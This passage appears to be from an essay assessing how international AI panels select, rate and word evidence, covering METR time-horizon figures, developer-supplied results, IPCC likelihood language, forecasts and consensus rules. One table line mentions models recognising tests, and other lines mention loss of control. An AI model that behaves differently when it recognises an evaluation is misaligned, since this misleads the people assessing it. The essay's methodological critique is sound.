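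The test used cases from a journal known for publishing difficult diagnostic puzzles, so it did not measure triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. An accuracy of 93% on 30 cases means 28 correct answers, and a system with a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 98% could plausibly have scored that. The test therefore cannot show that the product is better than one that scores 85%. The 85% may also come from a Microsoft experiment with some 300 cases from the same journal, in which case the two systems were not tested on the same set of cases.

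One member of the UN Panel works for Sberbank. Nothing suggests that he proposed the passage, and the members may have wanted an example from outside the United States. But the IPCC's rule on magazines would have required them to find a better source or leave the example out.

Errors also enter when authors shorten their own text. According to the executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, automated laboratories have increased the *speed of materials discovery* more than tenfold. In the main text, the tenfold increase is in *data throughput*, the amount of data a laboratory collects in a given time. A laboratory can collect ten times as much data without finding ten times as many materials. The main text also states that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes this to "over 60%" of jobs,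 gives the date as 1945 and omits the United States. Most ministers will read only the summary, so it needs the most careful checking.

### How medicine selects and rates studies

Medical researchers have worked for decades on how to judge a mixed body of evidence. They use a systematic review to decide which studies to include, then a rating system to decide how far to trust those studies as a whole.

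Suppose reviewers want to know whether chatbots help secondary-school students learn mathematics. Before looking at any results, they write a protocol that fixes which students, tools, comparisons and outcomes they will consider, and usually register it publicly. They then search several databases and publish their search terms. Two reviewers independently screen the titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full and record why they reject each one. They extract the results, judge how likely each study's design is to have biased its results, and combine the results statistically if the studies are similar enough. A diagram shows how many papers they found, rejected and kept. The main benefit is that outsiders can repeat the search and identify studies the reviewers missed.

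Many reviewers then use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. They rate the evidence separately for each outcome, such as exam results or enjoyment, because the same trials may be strong on one and weak on the other. The rating goes as follows:

1. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare groups they did not assign, normally starts at "low".
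2. Reviewers lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem of the five types in the table below.
3. They may raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if a higher dose produces a larger effect, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect rather than created it.
4. The result is high, moderate, low or very low certainty, published with the reasons for each change.

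| Reason to lower the rating | In medicine | In evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients or doctors knew who got the drug | The test answers were in the training data, or the model recognised the test |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody knows why | Scores differ between laboratories or set-ups |
| Indirectness | The patients were younger than those in the question | An exam stands in for real work, or an old model for a new one |
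| Imprecision | Too few patients | Too few tasks or attempts |
| Publication bias | Firms left unfavourable trials unpublished | Developers choose which test results to release |

All five problems clearly occur in AI research. Where the evidence resembles medical evidence, the whole system applies with little change. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice exercises than students without one, and those with a tutor designed to give hints solved 127% more. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one.

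The finding that an ordinary chatbot harmed exam performance would start with a rating of "high". Reviewers would probably lower it to "moderate" because the students all came from one country and used a model that developers have since replaced. They might well lower it to "low" for a claim about schools worldwide.

GRADE would also have changed how the UN Panel handled a disagreement about jobs. The Panel cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and a Danish study that found almost no effect. It calls the difference "evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". That may be true, but the studies also used different methods. The American study compared payroll records across ages and occupations, while the Danish study surveyed workers about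 their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records. A reviewer using GRADE would record an unexplained inconsistency and lower the rating. Researchers would have to apply the same method in both countries to attribute the difference to institutions.

Other parts of GRADE transfer badly. No one can run a randomised trial of losing control of an AI system, and a forecast for 2030 does not report observed outcomes. Most evidence on catastrophic risk would be rated "very low", which readers could mistake for a rating of the risk itself. Drugs also stay the same while researchers study them, whereas a developer may withdraw a model before the first independent paper on it appears.

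A full systematic review takes more than a year on average, so no panel could do one for every topic in an annual report. AI might shorten the screening, but the Panel's figure of roughly 60% less work comes from a single paper in the *Journal of Dentistry*, so the saving may differ for the literature on AI. In the meantime, the members could publish their search terms, the studies they rejected and why they rejected them for just the eight headline findings. Critics could then tell whether the members had overlooked contrary evidence on the points that matter most.

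### Tracing one figure to its source

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write in their executive summary that the length of software tasks leading systems can finish doubles every four to seven months. They attribute this to "one study" and give no reference. In the main text, a chart of the same trend shows a doubling time of 6.6 months, shortening to 4.6 months since October 2024. The members adapted the chart from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had analysed measurements by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. They also cite three METR publications directly.

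Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. They timed skilled people on many of the tasks and estimated the time for the rest, then let AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve that gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

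*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

*b* describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the value of *t* at which its probability of success is one half. A horizon of one hour therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, not that the model works for an hour. Most models finish much faster.

The length of task that a model is estimated to complete depends heavily on the success rate required. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, which is consistent with the 80% standard. A reader could conclude that the best systems of early 2026 managed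 either half an hour or five hours of work, and both figures would be right. The UN Panel gives no success rate in its summary or chart caption.

METR's more recent figures are higher and less certain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March.

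The doubling time also depends on where the trend line starts. METR's table of January 2026 gives three values.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |

The UN Panel's range of four to seven months for the doubling time corresponds to threefold to eightfold growth a year. It leaves out METR's fastest estimate, which covers the most recent period and implies seventeenfold growth. The members may have had a good reason, since a shorter period contains fewer models and Epoch's analysis gave a slower rate for nearly the same period. But they did not explain the choice, and a government that plans for eightfold growth will be badly unprepared if METR's fastest estimate is right.

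*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, so a handful of successes can move the estimate by hours. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, the original 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a scoring rule that a computer can apply, and success does not depend on persuading colleagues or remembering past projects.

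The UN Panel cites the May page but omits the warning about long tasks. The Panel writes that if the rate continues, AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". METR's tests cannot currently confirm this conditional prediction, because a task of one working week is more than twice as long as any they can reliably measure.

A more careful sentence would fit in the same space: "On METR's software tests, the length of task that leading models complete half the time has doubled every three to seven months, depending on the period; the tests cannot yet reliably measure tasks longer than about two working days." This version includes the source, the success rate and a limit of the tests, so a reader who doubts the claim knows where to check it.

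### Evidence from the companies under assessment

In the preliminary report, members of the UN Panel criticise how developers test their own products, writing that the companies largely design the safety evaluations and that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel rests its own claims about capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", including benchmark scores and the doubling time. They argue that the Panel cannot call self-assessment a weakness and also rely on it without explaining how it corrects for that weakness.

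The objection is right about the missing explanation, but "developer-adjacent" covers very different cases. METR does not develop frontier models or take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it depends on them for early access to models and has accepted free computing credits. By contrast, OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of the problems and solutions. The UN Panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, without mentioning OpenAI's role. On 12 June 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The rise is probably real, since such errors are unlikely to produce a 69-point gain, but both scores needed a caveat.

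Evidence that comes directly from a developer also varies in strength. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devotes a long box to what frontier models can do in cybersecurity, with Anthropic's Mythos as the main example. Three of the claims in the box could hardly differ more in how easy they are to check:

- Mythos found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic reported this, but any competent programmer can inspect the flaw.
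- Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla had worked with the model and may have been enthusiastic about it, but it has no reason to invent bugs in its own product.
- The best preview models scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws. Academics designed the test, but Anthropic restricted access to the model, so few outsiders could repeat it.

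The Panel presents all three in the same way. It would serve readers better by saying who ran each test and whether anyone else could repeat it.

#### Independent replication

The best correction is for someone without a stake in the result to repeat the test. Assessors do not run experiments themselves, but they can report whether anyone has replicated a finding and treat a single company's result as provisional until someone has. METR makes replication partly possible by publishing the data and code behind its estimates. However, it keeps many of its tasks secret because a model that had seen the solutions in training would score too well, so outsiders can check its calculations more easily than they can repeat its tests. To test an unreleased model, they also need the developer's permission.

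#### Labels of provenance

Writers can at least mark where evidence comes from. In the reference list of the 2025 Safety Report, an asterisk marks works that an AI company published, and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. This takes little work, and the UN Panel could do the same in its next report. But the asterisk would miss some important cases, such as METR's work, which depends on access, and the magazine article that repeated Sber's claim. The experiments on conflicts of interest described earlier also suggest that readers adjust too little when they see such a label. Writers should therefore make the adjustment themselves, by choosing weaker wording or looking for a second source.

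A common rule of thumb is to trust companies more when they admit something against their own interest. This works well for ordinary product faults but is less reliable for dangerous capabilities, because announcing that a model is too powerful to release may both frighten regulators and attract investors. If assessors cannot tell whether an alarming result helps or hurts the company, they should not count it as an admission against interest.

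#### Trusted intermediaries

Neither method helps with results that companies never publish. Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would collect confidential data from developers, then filter, combine and anonymise it before passing it to scientists. The data could include test results, usage statistics and observed harms. Developers might cooperate if the law required reporting or protected companies that reported honestly. One participant in the workshop behind the paper reported meaningful interest from industry.

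Aviation has had something similar since 1976. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator that licenses them. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the regulator normally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Anonymity would be harder for an AI intermediary to provide because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so an expert could often guess which company a result came from.

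The paper suggests national AI safety institutes for the role, since they already have technical staff and contacts with developers. For the Safety Report, choosing the UK AI Security Institute would create a problem, because its staff already share the secretariat's work. The institute would be advising on a text that relied partly on confidential evidence it had supplied itself. Another institute, or several together, would be a better choice.

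Suppose five developers had to send an intermediary the results of the same test for every new model. The intermediary could publish how many models passed, without naming them, and assessors could write that three of the five had crossed a certain threshold. If reporting were voluntary, the two developers with the worst results might send nothing, and the published figures would make the models look better than they are.

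## Stating uncertainty when the evidence is thin

An assessor who has test results from only three of five developers must still choose between "may", "probably" and "will" when describing the danger. If she means a 10% chance and a minister reads 60%, her careful selection of sources does little to help the minister understand the risk. Under paragraph 10 of the 2024 rules, writers should acknowledge the limits of their evidence, but the rules do not specify which words to use.

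### The IPCC's calibrated language

Climate scientists have worked on this problem for longer. IPCC authors use calibrated language, in which terms such as "likely" and "high confidence" have fixed meanings. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version used in the last two full assessments.

Authors rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Confidence should increase with more evidence and more agreement, but no formula connects them, so two teams could rate the same literature differently. Each team therefore has to explain its rating in the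 chapter.

Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number. If authors can estimate the probability of an outcome from measurements, models or a systematic survey of experts, they may express it in a separate set of terms.

| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
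| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. In its 2021 report on physical science, the IPCC called it virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent across most land regions since the 1950s, but had low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "improbable" will wrongly conclude that the number of cyclones has probably not changed.

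Authors should be no more precise than the evidence allows. If they cannot tell whether an effect is positive or negative, they report the evidence and agreement and leave out the confidence level. If they know the direction but not the size, they can add a confidence level. If they can defend a range, they give its probability where possible. If they can defend a full distribution, they report it, including its extremes. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report those extremes because an improbable outcome can still matter a great deal if severe or irreversible.

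They also advise authors to rate causes and effects separately, which would suit AI well. Experts may doubt that amateurs will get a model that can design a dangerous virus, but still be almost certain that such a virus would kill many people if someone released it. A single rating for the whole chain would hide the part they are sure of.

### How readers misread the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports*, tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. At the University of Illinois, 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought consistent with the sentence.

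One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's full numerical range next to each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it. The table below combines the first two groups, who saw no numbers in the text, and separately combines the last two, who did.

| Term | IPCC's meaning in 2007 | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and numbers |
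|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers who saw the terms without numbers interpreted them as closer to 50%, and their median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the participants thought that "very likely" meant less than 70%. Access to the IPCC's table barely helped, raising the share of cases in which a volunteer's range for a term fell wholly within the IPCC's range from 6.1% to 13.5%. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

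The experiment probably exaggerates the confusion over the two negative terms. To get enough sentences with each term, the researchers rewrote four of them, and some became double negatives, similar to "it is very unlikely that heat waves will not become more frequent". These may have confused some volunteers. But double negatives cannot explain why volunteers misread "very likely", or why numbers helped, since all the groups read the same sentences.

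A much larger study found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the study, which Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014 using almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they interpreted them more accurately when numbers appeared next to the words. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, adding the numbers doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

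Budescu also wants the IPCC to move its cut-offs closer to ordinary usage. When he and other colleagues derived cut-offs from how Americans use the terms, about 40% of British and Australian readings matched them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, so most still did not match. Both studies tested members of the public, and officials who work with such reports may do better.

An AI panel can easily write "likely (66–100%)" each time it uses the term, instead of relying on a table at the front of the report to define the terms. This matters more for the UN Panel than for most bodies, because governments will read its findings in many languages, and the 2014 study found that including the numbers made the terms' meanings more similar across languages.

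### What the two AI reports do

Neither AI body gives such a scale in the opening pages of its latest report. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and his co-writers use "likely" for very different kinds of claims: AI adoption "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and energy shortages will "likely" not stop developers from using more computing power before the end of the decade. In each case they might mean 60% or 95%. A survey could check the first claim today, but the second has no date and the third depends on what companies and utilities build.

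Bengio and colleagues are more careful to say what kind of evidence they have. They explain that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while the evidence for others comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also list evidence gaps in each section. This gives readers some of the information that the IPCC's evidence ratings provide, but they have to work out for themselves how the general description applies to individual findings.

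Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also wrote a chapter on evidence gaps. They write in their executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". That statement would be true whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in two.

A scale would help most with the Safety Report's statement about the rest of the decade. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI progress until 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This covers every possibility except AI getting worse, so the statement can hardly turn out to be false. It does show that they could not rule out any of these paths, and they add that experts have little consensus on which is most likely.

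IPCC authors would break the statement into separate claims and rate each one. The ratings below are only an illustration, based on the evidence in the 2026 edition.

| Claim | Evidence in the 2026 edition | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can keep increasing the computing power for training at the current rate until about 2030 | Studies of chips and energy find no hard limit, but investors may lose interest | Medium evidence, medium agreement |
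| AI will keep improving as computing power grows | The pattern has held from small models to the largest, but may break down; experts disagree about progress outside mathematics and programming | Medium evidence, low agreement |
| AI will greatly speed up AI research | Mixed test results and a small survey of forecasters | Limited evidence, low agreement |

A minister would learn from this that the outlook for data centres is much better understood than the outlook for automated research, and where new studies would be most useful. She would also be less likely to give each of the three paths a one-in-three chance, as she might if the report only listed them.

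The IPCC's scheme could not supply the missing probabilities. It does not allow even a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, so assessors using it could give only the rating in the last row. Climate scientists can often go further because they can compare their physical models with more than a century of measurements. AI researchers have trend lines covering a few years and no accepted theory of when the trends will end.

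### Scenarios and forecasts

Bengio and his co-authors try to fill this gap with scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters.

The OECD describes four scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems will do tasks that take people hours, but will need a lot of help. If it slows, they will be useful assistants for clearly defined work. If it continues, they will complete many professional tasks that take a person a month, and if it accelerates, they will match or surpass people in cognitive work generally. The OECD pairs each scenario with a historical comparison, such as airliners, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 before their speed levelled off, or DNA sequencing, whose cost and speed improved faster than exponentially for two decades.

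In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) deliberately assign no probabilities to these scenarios. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. The scenarios are also not an independent check on the Safety Report, since the nine outside experts whom Hobbs and colleagues thank by name include Bengio and six senior advisers to the 2026 edition.

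The analysis stops at October 2025, and the simplest version of its stall scenario, in which progress ends after 2025, is now out of date. The time horizon that METR measured for the best models at least tripled between November 2025 and March 2026. A government that planned for AI to stay as it was in late 2025 would already be wrong, although progress could still stall at a higher level.

The IPCC does not assign probabilities to its scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions either, since emissions depend on what governments and companies decide to do. But it does estimate what would follow from each scenario. In its middle scenario, for example, the world will very likely be 2.1 to 3.5 °C warmer by the end of the century than in the late nineteenth century. The OECD's scenarios, by contrast, describe what AI could do in 2030 but do not estimate how many successful cyberattacks or lost jobs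 to expect, so a minister cannot use them to compare the damage in different futures.

When experts give forecasts as probabilities, readers can check how often they are right, which they cannot do if the experts only call outcomes "plausible". Bengio and colleagues report that experts saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath test by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Five months later, the UN Panel reported a best FrontierMath score of 88%. The two figures may not cover the same problems, but the experts seem to have been too cautious by several years. One early result does not refute a 50% forecast, but over dozens of questions, readers can check whether outcomes these experts call 50% likely happen about half the time.

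Forecasters also disagree in informative ways. In a separate pilot study that the Safety Report cites, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' median apparently rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Their lower estimate may therefore reflect doubt that AI will get that good more than doubt about what would follow. A panel that published only the average of the two medians, 14%, would hide both the disagreement and this possible reason for it.

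### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers cannot wait until all of this is settled. Both AI bodies describe this evidence dilemma but stress different parts of it. Bengio and colleagues mention the risks of acting too late and of acting too early, which could entrench measures that do not work. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns only that the evidence may come too late.

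Acting too early does have drawbacks, and they can last. In 1865, the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and it did not exempt light vehicles until 1896.

How a panel words its findings can influence the choice. Scientists usually try harder to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist than to avoid missing one that does. This caution suits research journals, where a false discovery can mislead other researchers for years, but a panel that follows it will often report "no conclusive evidence" of a danger that is quite probable. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that authors can frame a finding to avoid either error, and that the framing affects which information they emphasise.

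In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Researchers can more easily document harms that have happened before and are easy to measure. Companies choose what to disclose about their products, and much AI research depends on their money. A risk that is new, diffuse or visible only inside a company will therefore look poorly supported for longer than other risks, however serious it is. They also compare the debate with earlier ones in which tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

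The three want governments to base regulation on evidence, and they want the first rules to produce that evidence. They list 15 goals for these rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. When the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, tobacco companies were disputing evidence that was already strong. For several AI risks, even researchers with no stake in the industry find the evidence thin. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for more proof, but governments cannot use it to decide how much proof to demand.

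In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should follow scientific understanding rather than hype, and that policymakers first have to settle what counts as credible evidence, because standards differ between policy fields. They also argue that policy should help researchers produce evidence faster. They recommend incentives to test models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

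The two papers recommend much the same things, although their titles suggest opposing positions. Both say governments should find out more about what companies build, have independent people test it, and keep track of what goes wrong. Neither group treats missing evidence as a reason to do nothing. Casper and Bommasani were both in the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report. Their groups differ mainly in whether they worry more about governments using the demand for proof as an excuse not to act or about governments regulating on the basis of speculation.

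The shared proposals impose relatively little burden, which makes them easier to agree on. They do not settle whether a government should restrict a dangerous model while the evidence is still incomplete.

### When a precaution pays

Simple arithmetic helps with that decision. Suppose a precaution has a burden of 1, in any unit, and fully prevents a harm of 50. If the harm has probability *p*, the precaution prevents 50*p* of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 2%. If the precaution only halves the probability of the harm, it prevents 25*p* on average, and the threshold rises to 4%.

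Such thresholds are often far below what a scientist would call proof. They can also fall in the middle of a verbal category. An IPCC author would describe harms with probabilities of 1.5% and 8% as "very unlikely", but the precaution is worth taking only against the second. For decisions about severe harms, a panel should give numbers if it can.

AI risks are difficult to quantify. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that this works less well for AI because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. The paper also finds few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios.

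Estimates of an attack's probability can span a wide range even when every step is listed. Suppose an attack requires four steps, and experts put the chance of each, given that the previous ones succeed, between 20% and 60%. The attack's probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if every step is at the low end, and 0.6⁴, or 13%, if every step is at the high end. Two experts who differ only moderately about each step can therefore disagree about whether a precaution against the attack is worthwhile.

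Research can narrow the range for *p*, and economists can estimate some of the costs. But the figure of 50 also depends on how much weight people give to lives, money and freedoms. The precaution may also cost one country's companies money while it protects people elsewhere. People also differ in how much risk they will accept. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose in fires, and a government that thinks about catastrophes the same way will act even when *p* is well below 2%. Expertise on AI can't settle whether a government should be that cautious.

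Waiting can be reasonable if it brings knowledge. Suppose a government could learn within a year whether a danger is real. If it is real, the harm will certainly happen unless somebody prevents it, and there is a 20% chance that it happens during that year. If the danger is real and the government waits, it therefore has a 20% chance of losing 50 and an 80% chance of paying 1 for the precaution later. If the danger is not real, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is 10.8*p*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, compared with 1 for acting now. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost as long as *p* is below about 9%.

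This calculation assumes that the evidence will arrive. If nobody does the tests, the government will face much the same choice a year later, having run the risk without learning anything. A government that wants to wait therefore has a particular reason to adopt the measures that Casper, Bommasani and their colleagues recommend.

A finding of "no conclusive evidence" is consistent with a probability of harm of 0.1% or 30%. If the harm would cost 50, the expected loss is 0.05 at the lower probability and 15 at the higher. A precaution that costs 1 is therefore worth taking only at the higher probability, and one that costs 20 is too expensive at either. A panel that may not recommend policies can still give governments the probability estimates they need for this comparison. It could write: "Nobody has shown that current models make such an attack possible. Our members' estimates of the chance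 that one succeeds by 2030 range from 0.5% to 8%."

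## Consensus: how agreement is reached and dissent recorded

Panel members can publish a report together even if their estimates of the chance of an attack range from 0.5% to 8%. Suppose 40 experts are discussing the sentence "AI agents can break into a small company's network without human help". Thirty-one accept it, five are unsure and four think it is wrong. The panel's decision rule determines whether the sentence goes into the report.

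| Rule | What the sentence needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member endorses it | Fails, and the five unsure members alone would be enough to stop it |
| Absence of objection | Nobody insists on blocking it | Depends on how strongly the four feel |
| Broad agreement | Most members accept it, with no fixed number | Probably passes |
| Two-thirds vote | 27 of 40 votes | Passes |
| Decision by the chair | The chair accepts it after hearing the others | Depends on the chair |

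The rule also affects how members behave before the group decides. Under unanimity, one of the four can refuse to sign until the sentence reads "AI agents may be able to assist with some intrusions". Everyone can accept that version, but readers learn much less from it. If only an objection can stop a sentence, silence counts as consent, and the five unsure members appear to agree. Broad agreement is flexible, but it gives a lot of power to whoever judges that the group has reached it. A vote produces a clear count, but 27 members could use it to ignore the other 13.

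A vote shows readers how many of the experts believe a claim, although it cannot make the claim true and some scientists dislike voting on facts. Working groups at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) normally seek consensus, but the one that classified processed meat as a cause of cancer in 2015 reported that a majority of its members had found the evidence in humans sufficient. Members of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs vote simultaneously, so that nobody can copy an earlier vote, and then explain their votes in public.

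The IPCC's member governments must try to reach consensus on a report. If they fail, those who disagree explain their views and can ask to have them recorded. Scientific disagreements belong in the report itself, and disagreements about policy or procedure belong in the record of the meeting.

### The procedure in the 2024 rules

Paragraphs 31 to 33 of the 2024 rules combine several of these methods. The Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to consensus. If the members are still divided after their meetings, the Chair decides on the substance, and anyone who still disagrees with the near-final version may have their disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

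The UK government did not define consensus in the rules, so it is unclear how long the Chair must try to reach it. The Chair does not have to explain his decision. A dissenter can write a dissent note without giving reasons, and nobody has to reply to it.

The right to a note is also limited to members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Writers and senior advisers do not have it, although they include some of the people who know the evidence best. If Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell, both senior advisers to the 2026 edition, objected to the same sentence for opposite reasons, the rules would not entitle either of them to a footnote.

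Their disagreement could still appear under paragraph 8, which calls for an account of disagreement in the wider expert community and its causes. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, contains good examples. Some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Experts often disagreed about the gravest risks because they had different expectations of how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well that would work. This explanation is more useful to a minister than most dissent notes would be, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

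The rules contain no procedure for disagreements among the writers. In 2024, when the rules undoubtedly gave the Chair the final say, Bengio wrote that the writers "collectively had full discretion". The 2026 edition's similar wording, that they "jointly had full discretion", is therefore no sign that they have since taken over the final say.

In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as in the interim one, the UK government printed a statement that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair" or of any individual writer or adviser. Read literally, this means that none of the 96 experts who produced the report agreed with it. Bengio and colleagues removed that implication in 2026 by adding the word "necessarily".

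### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI say their preliminary report represents a "broad consensus". They do not define the term, except to say that each member need not endorse every point. They also call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".

Such disclaimers are common and often sensible. Pouget and colleagues, a group of 24, also warn that authorship does not imply agreement with every point in their paper. A specialist in African languages should not have to vouch for a sentence about flaws in operating systems. The disclaimer is harmless if each of the UN Panel's 40 members rejects a different minor sentence. But the same disclaimer would also cover a case in which 12 of them reject the same headline finding, which readers badly need to know about.

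### The proposal for a two-thirds vote

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, set fixed thresholds for agreement in the Oxford plan, whose advisory council was described earlier. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would agree on the annual report by consensus, with a norm of including all credible positions. Four working groups would supply the committee with more specialised reports, which would need a two-thirds majority. The annual report would then go to the advisory council of 40 governments, which would aim for consensus but could approve the report with the support of two-thirds of its members.

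Each passage of the experts' text would stand unless 27 of the 40 governments agreed to change it, so 14 governments could keep a sentence that the other 26 disliked. Any government could add a footnote of dissent. The proposed advisory councils for industry and for civil society could add footnotes too, but only if all their members agreed.

Morse and colleagues defend the threshold mainly because it is faster. The IPCC relies on consensus but has years to reach it, whereas an annual report would soon be out of date. Under their plan, no single government could hold up the text, and each would get the right to a footnote in place of its veto. The drawback is that 27 governments could overrule the scientists on a scientific point. The norm of including all credible positions would also lead members to argue about which positions are credible, and a member alone in her view would be most likely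 to lose that argument.

The UN did not adopt the plan, but its 40 experts could still use a two-thirds rule for their own findings.

### The Irish dissent

The "Differing views" appendix to the interim edition of the Safety Report contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, then the country's research funder. None of the other 31 members of the Expert Advisory Panel contributed one. In a Business Post interview before publication, *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*, Seoighe had nonetheless called the report crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate AI.

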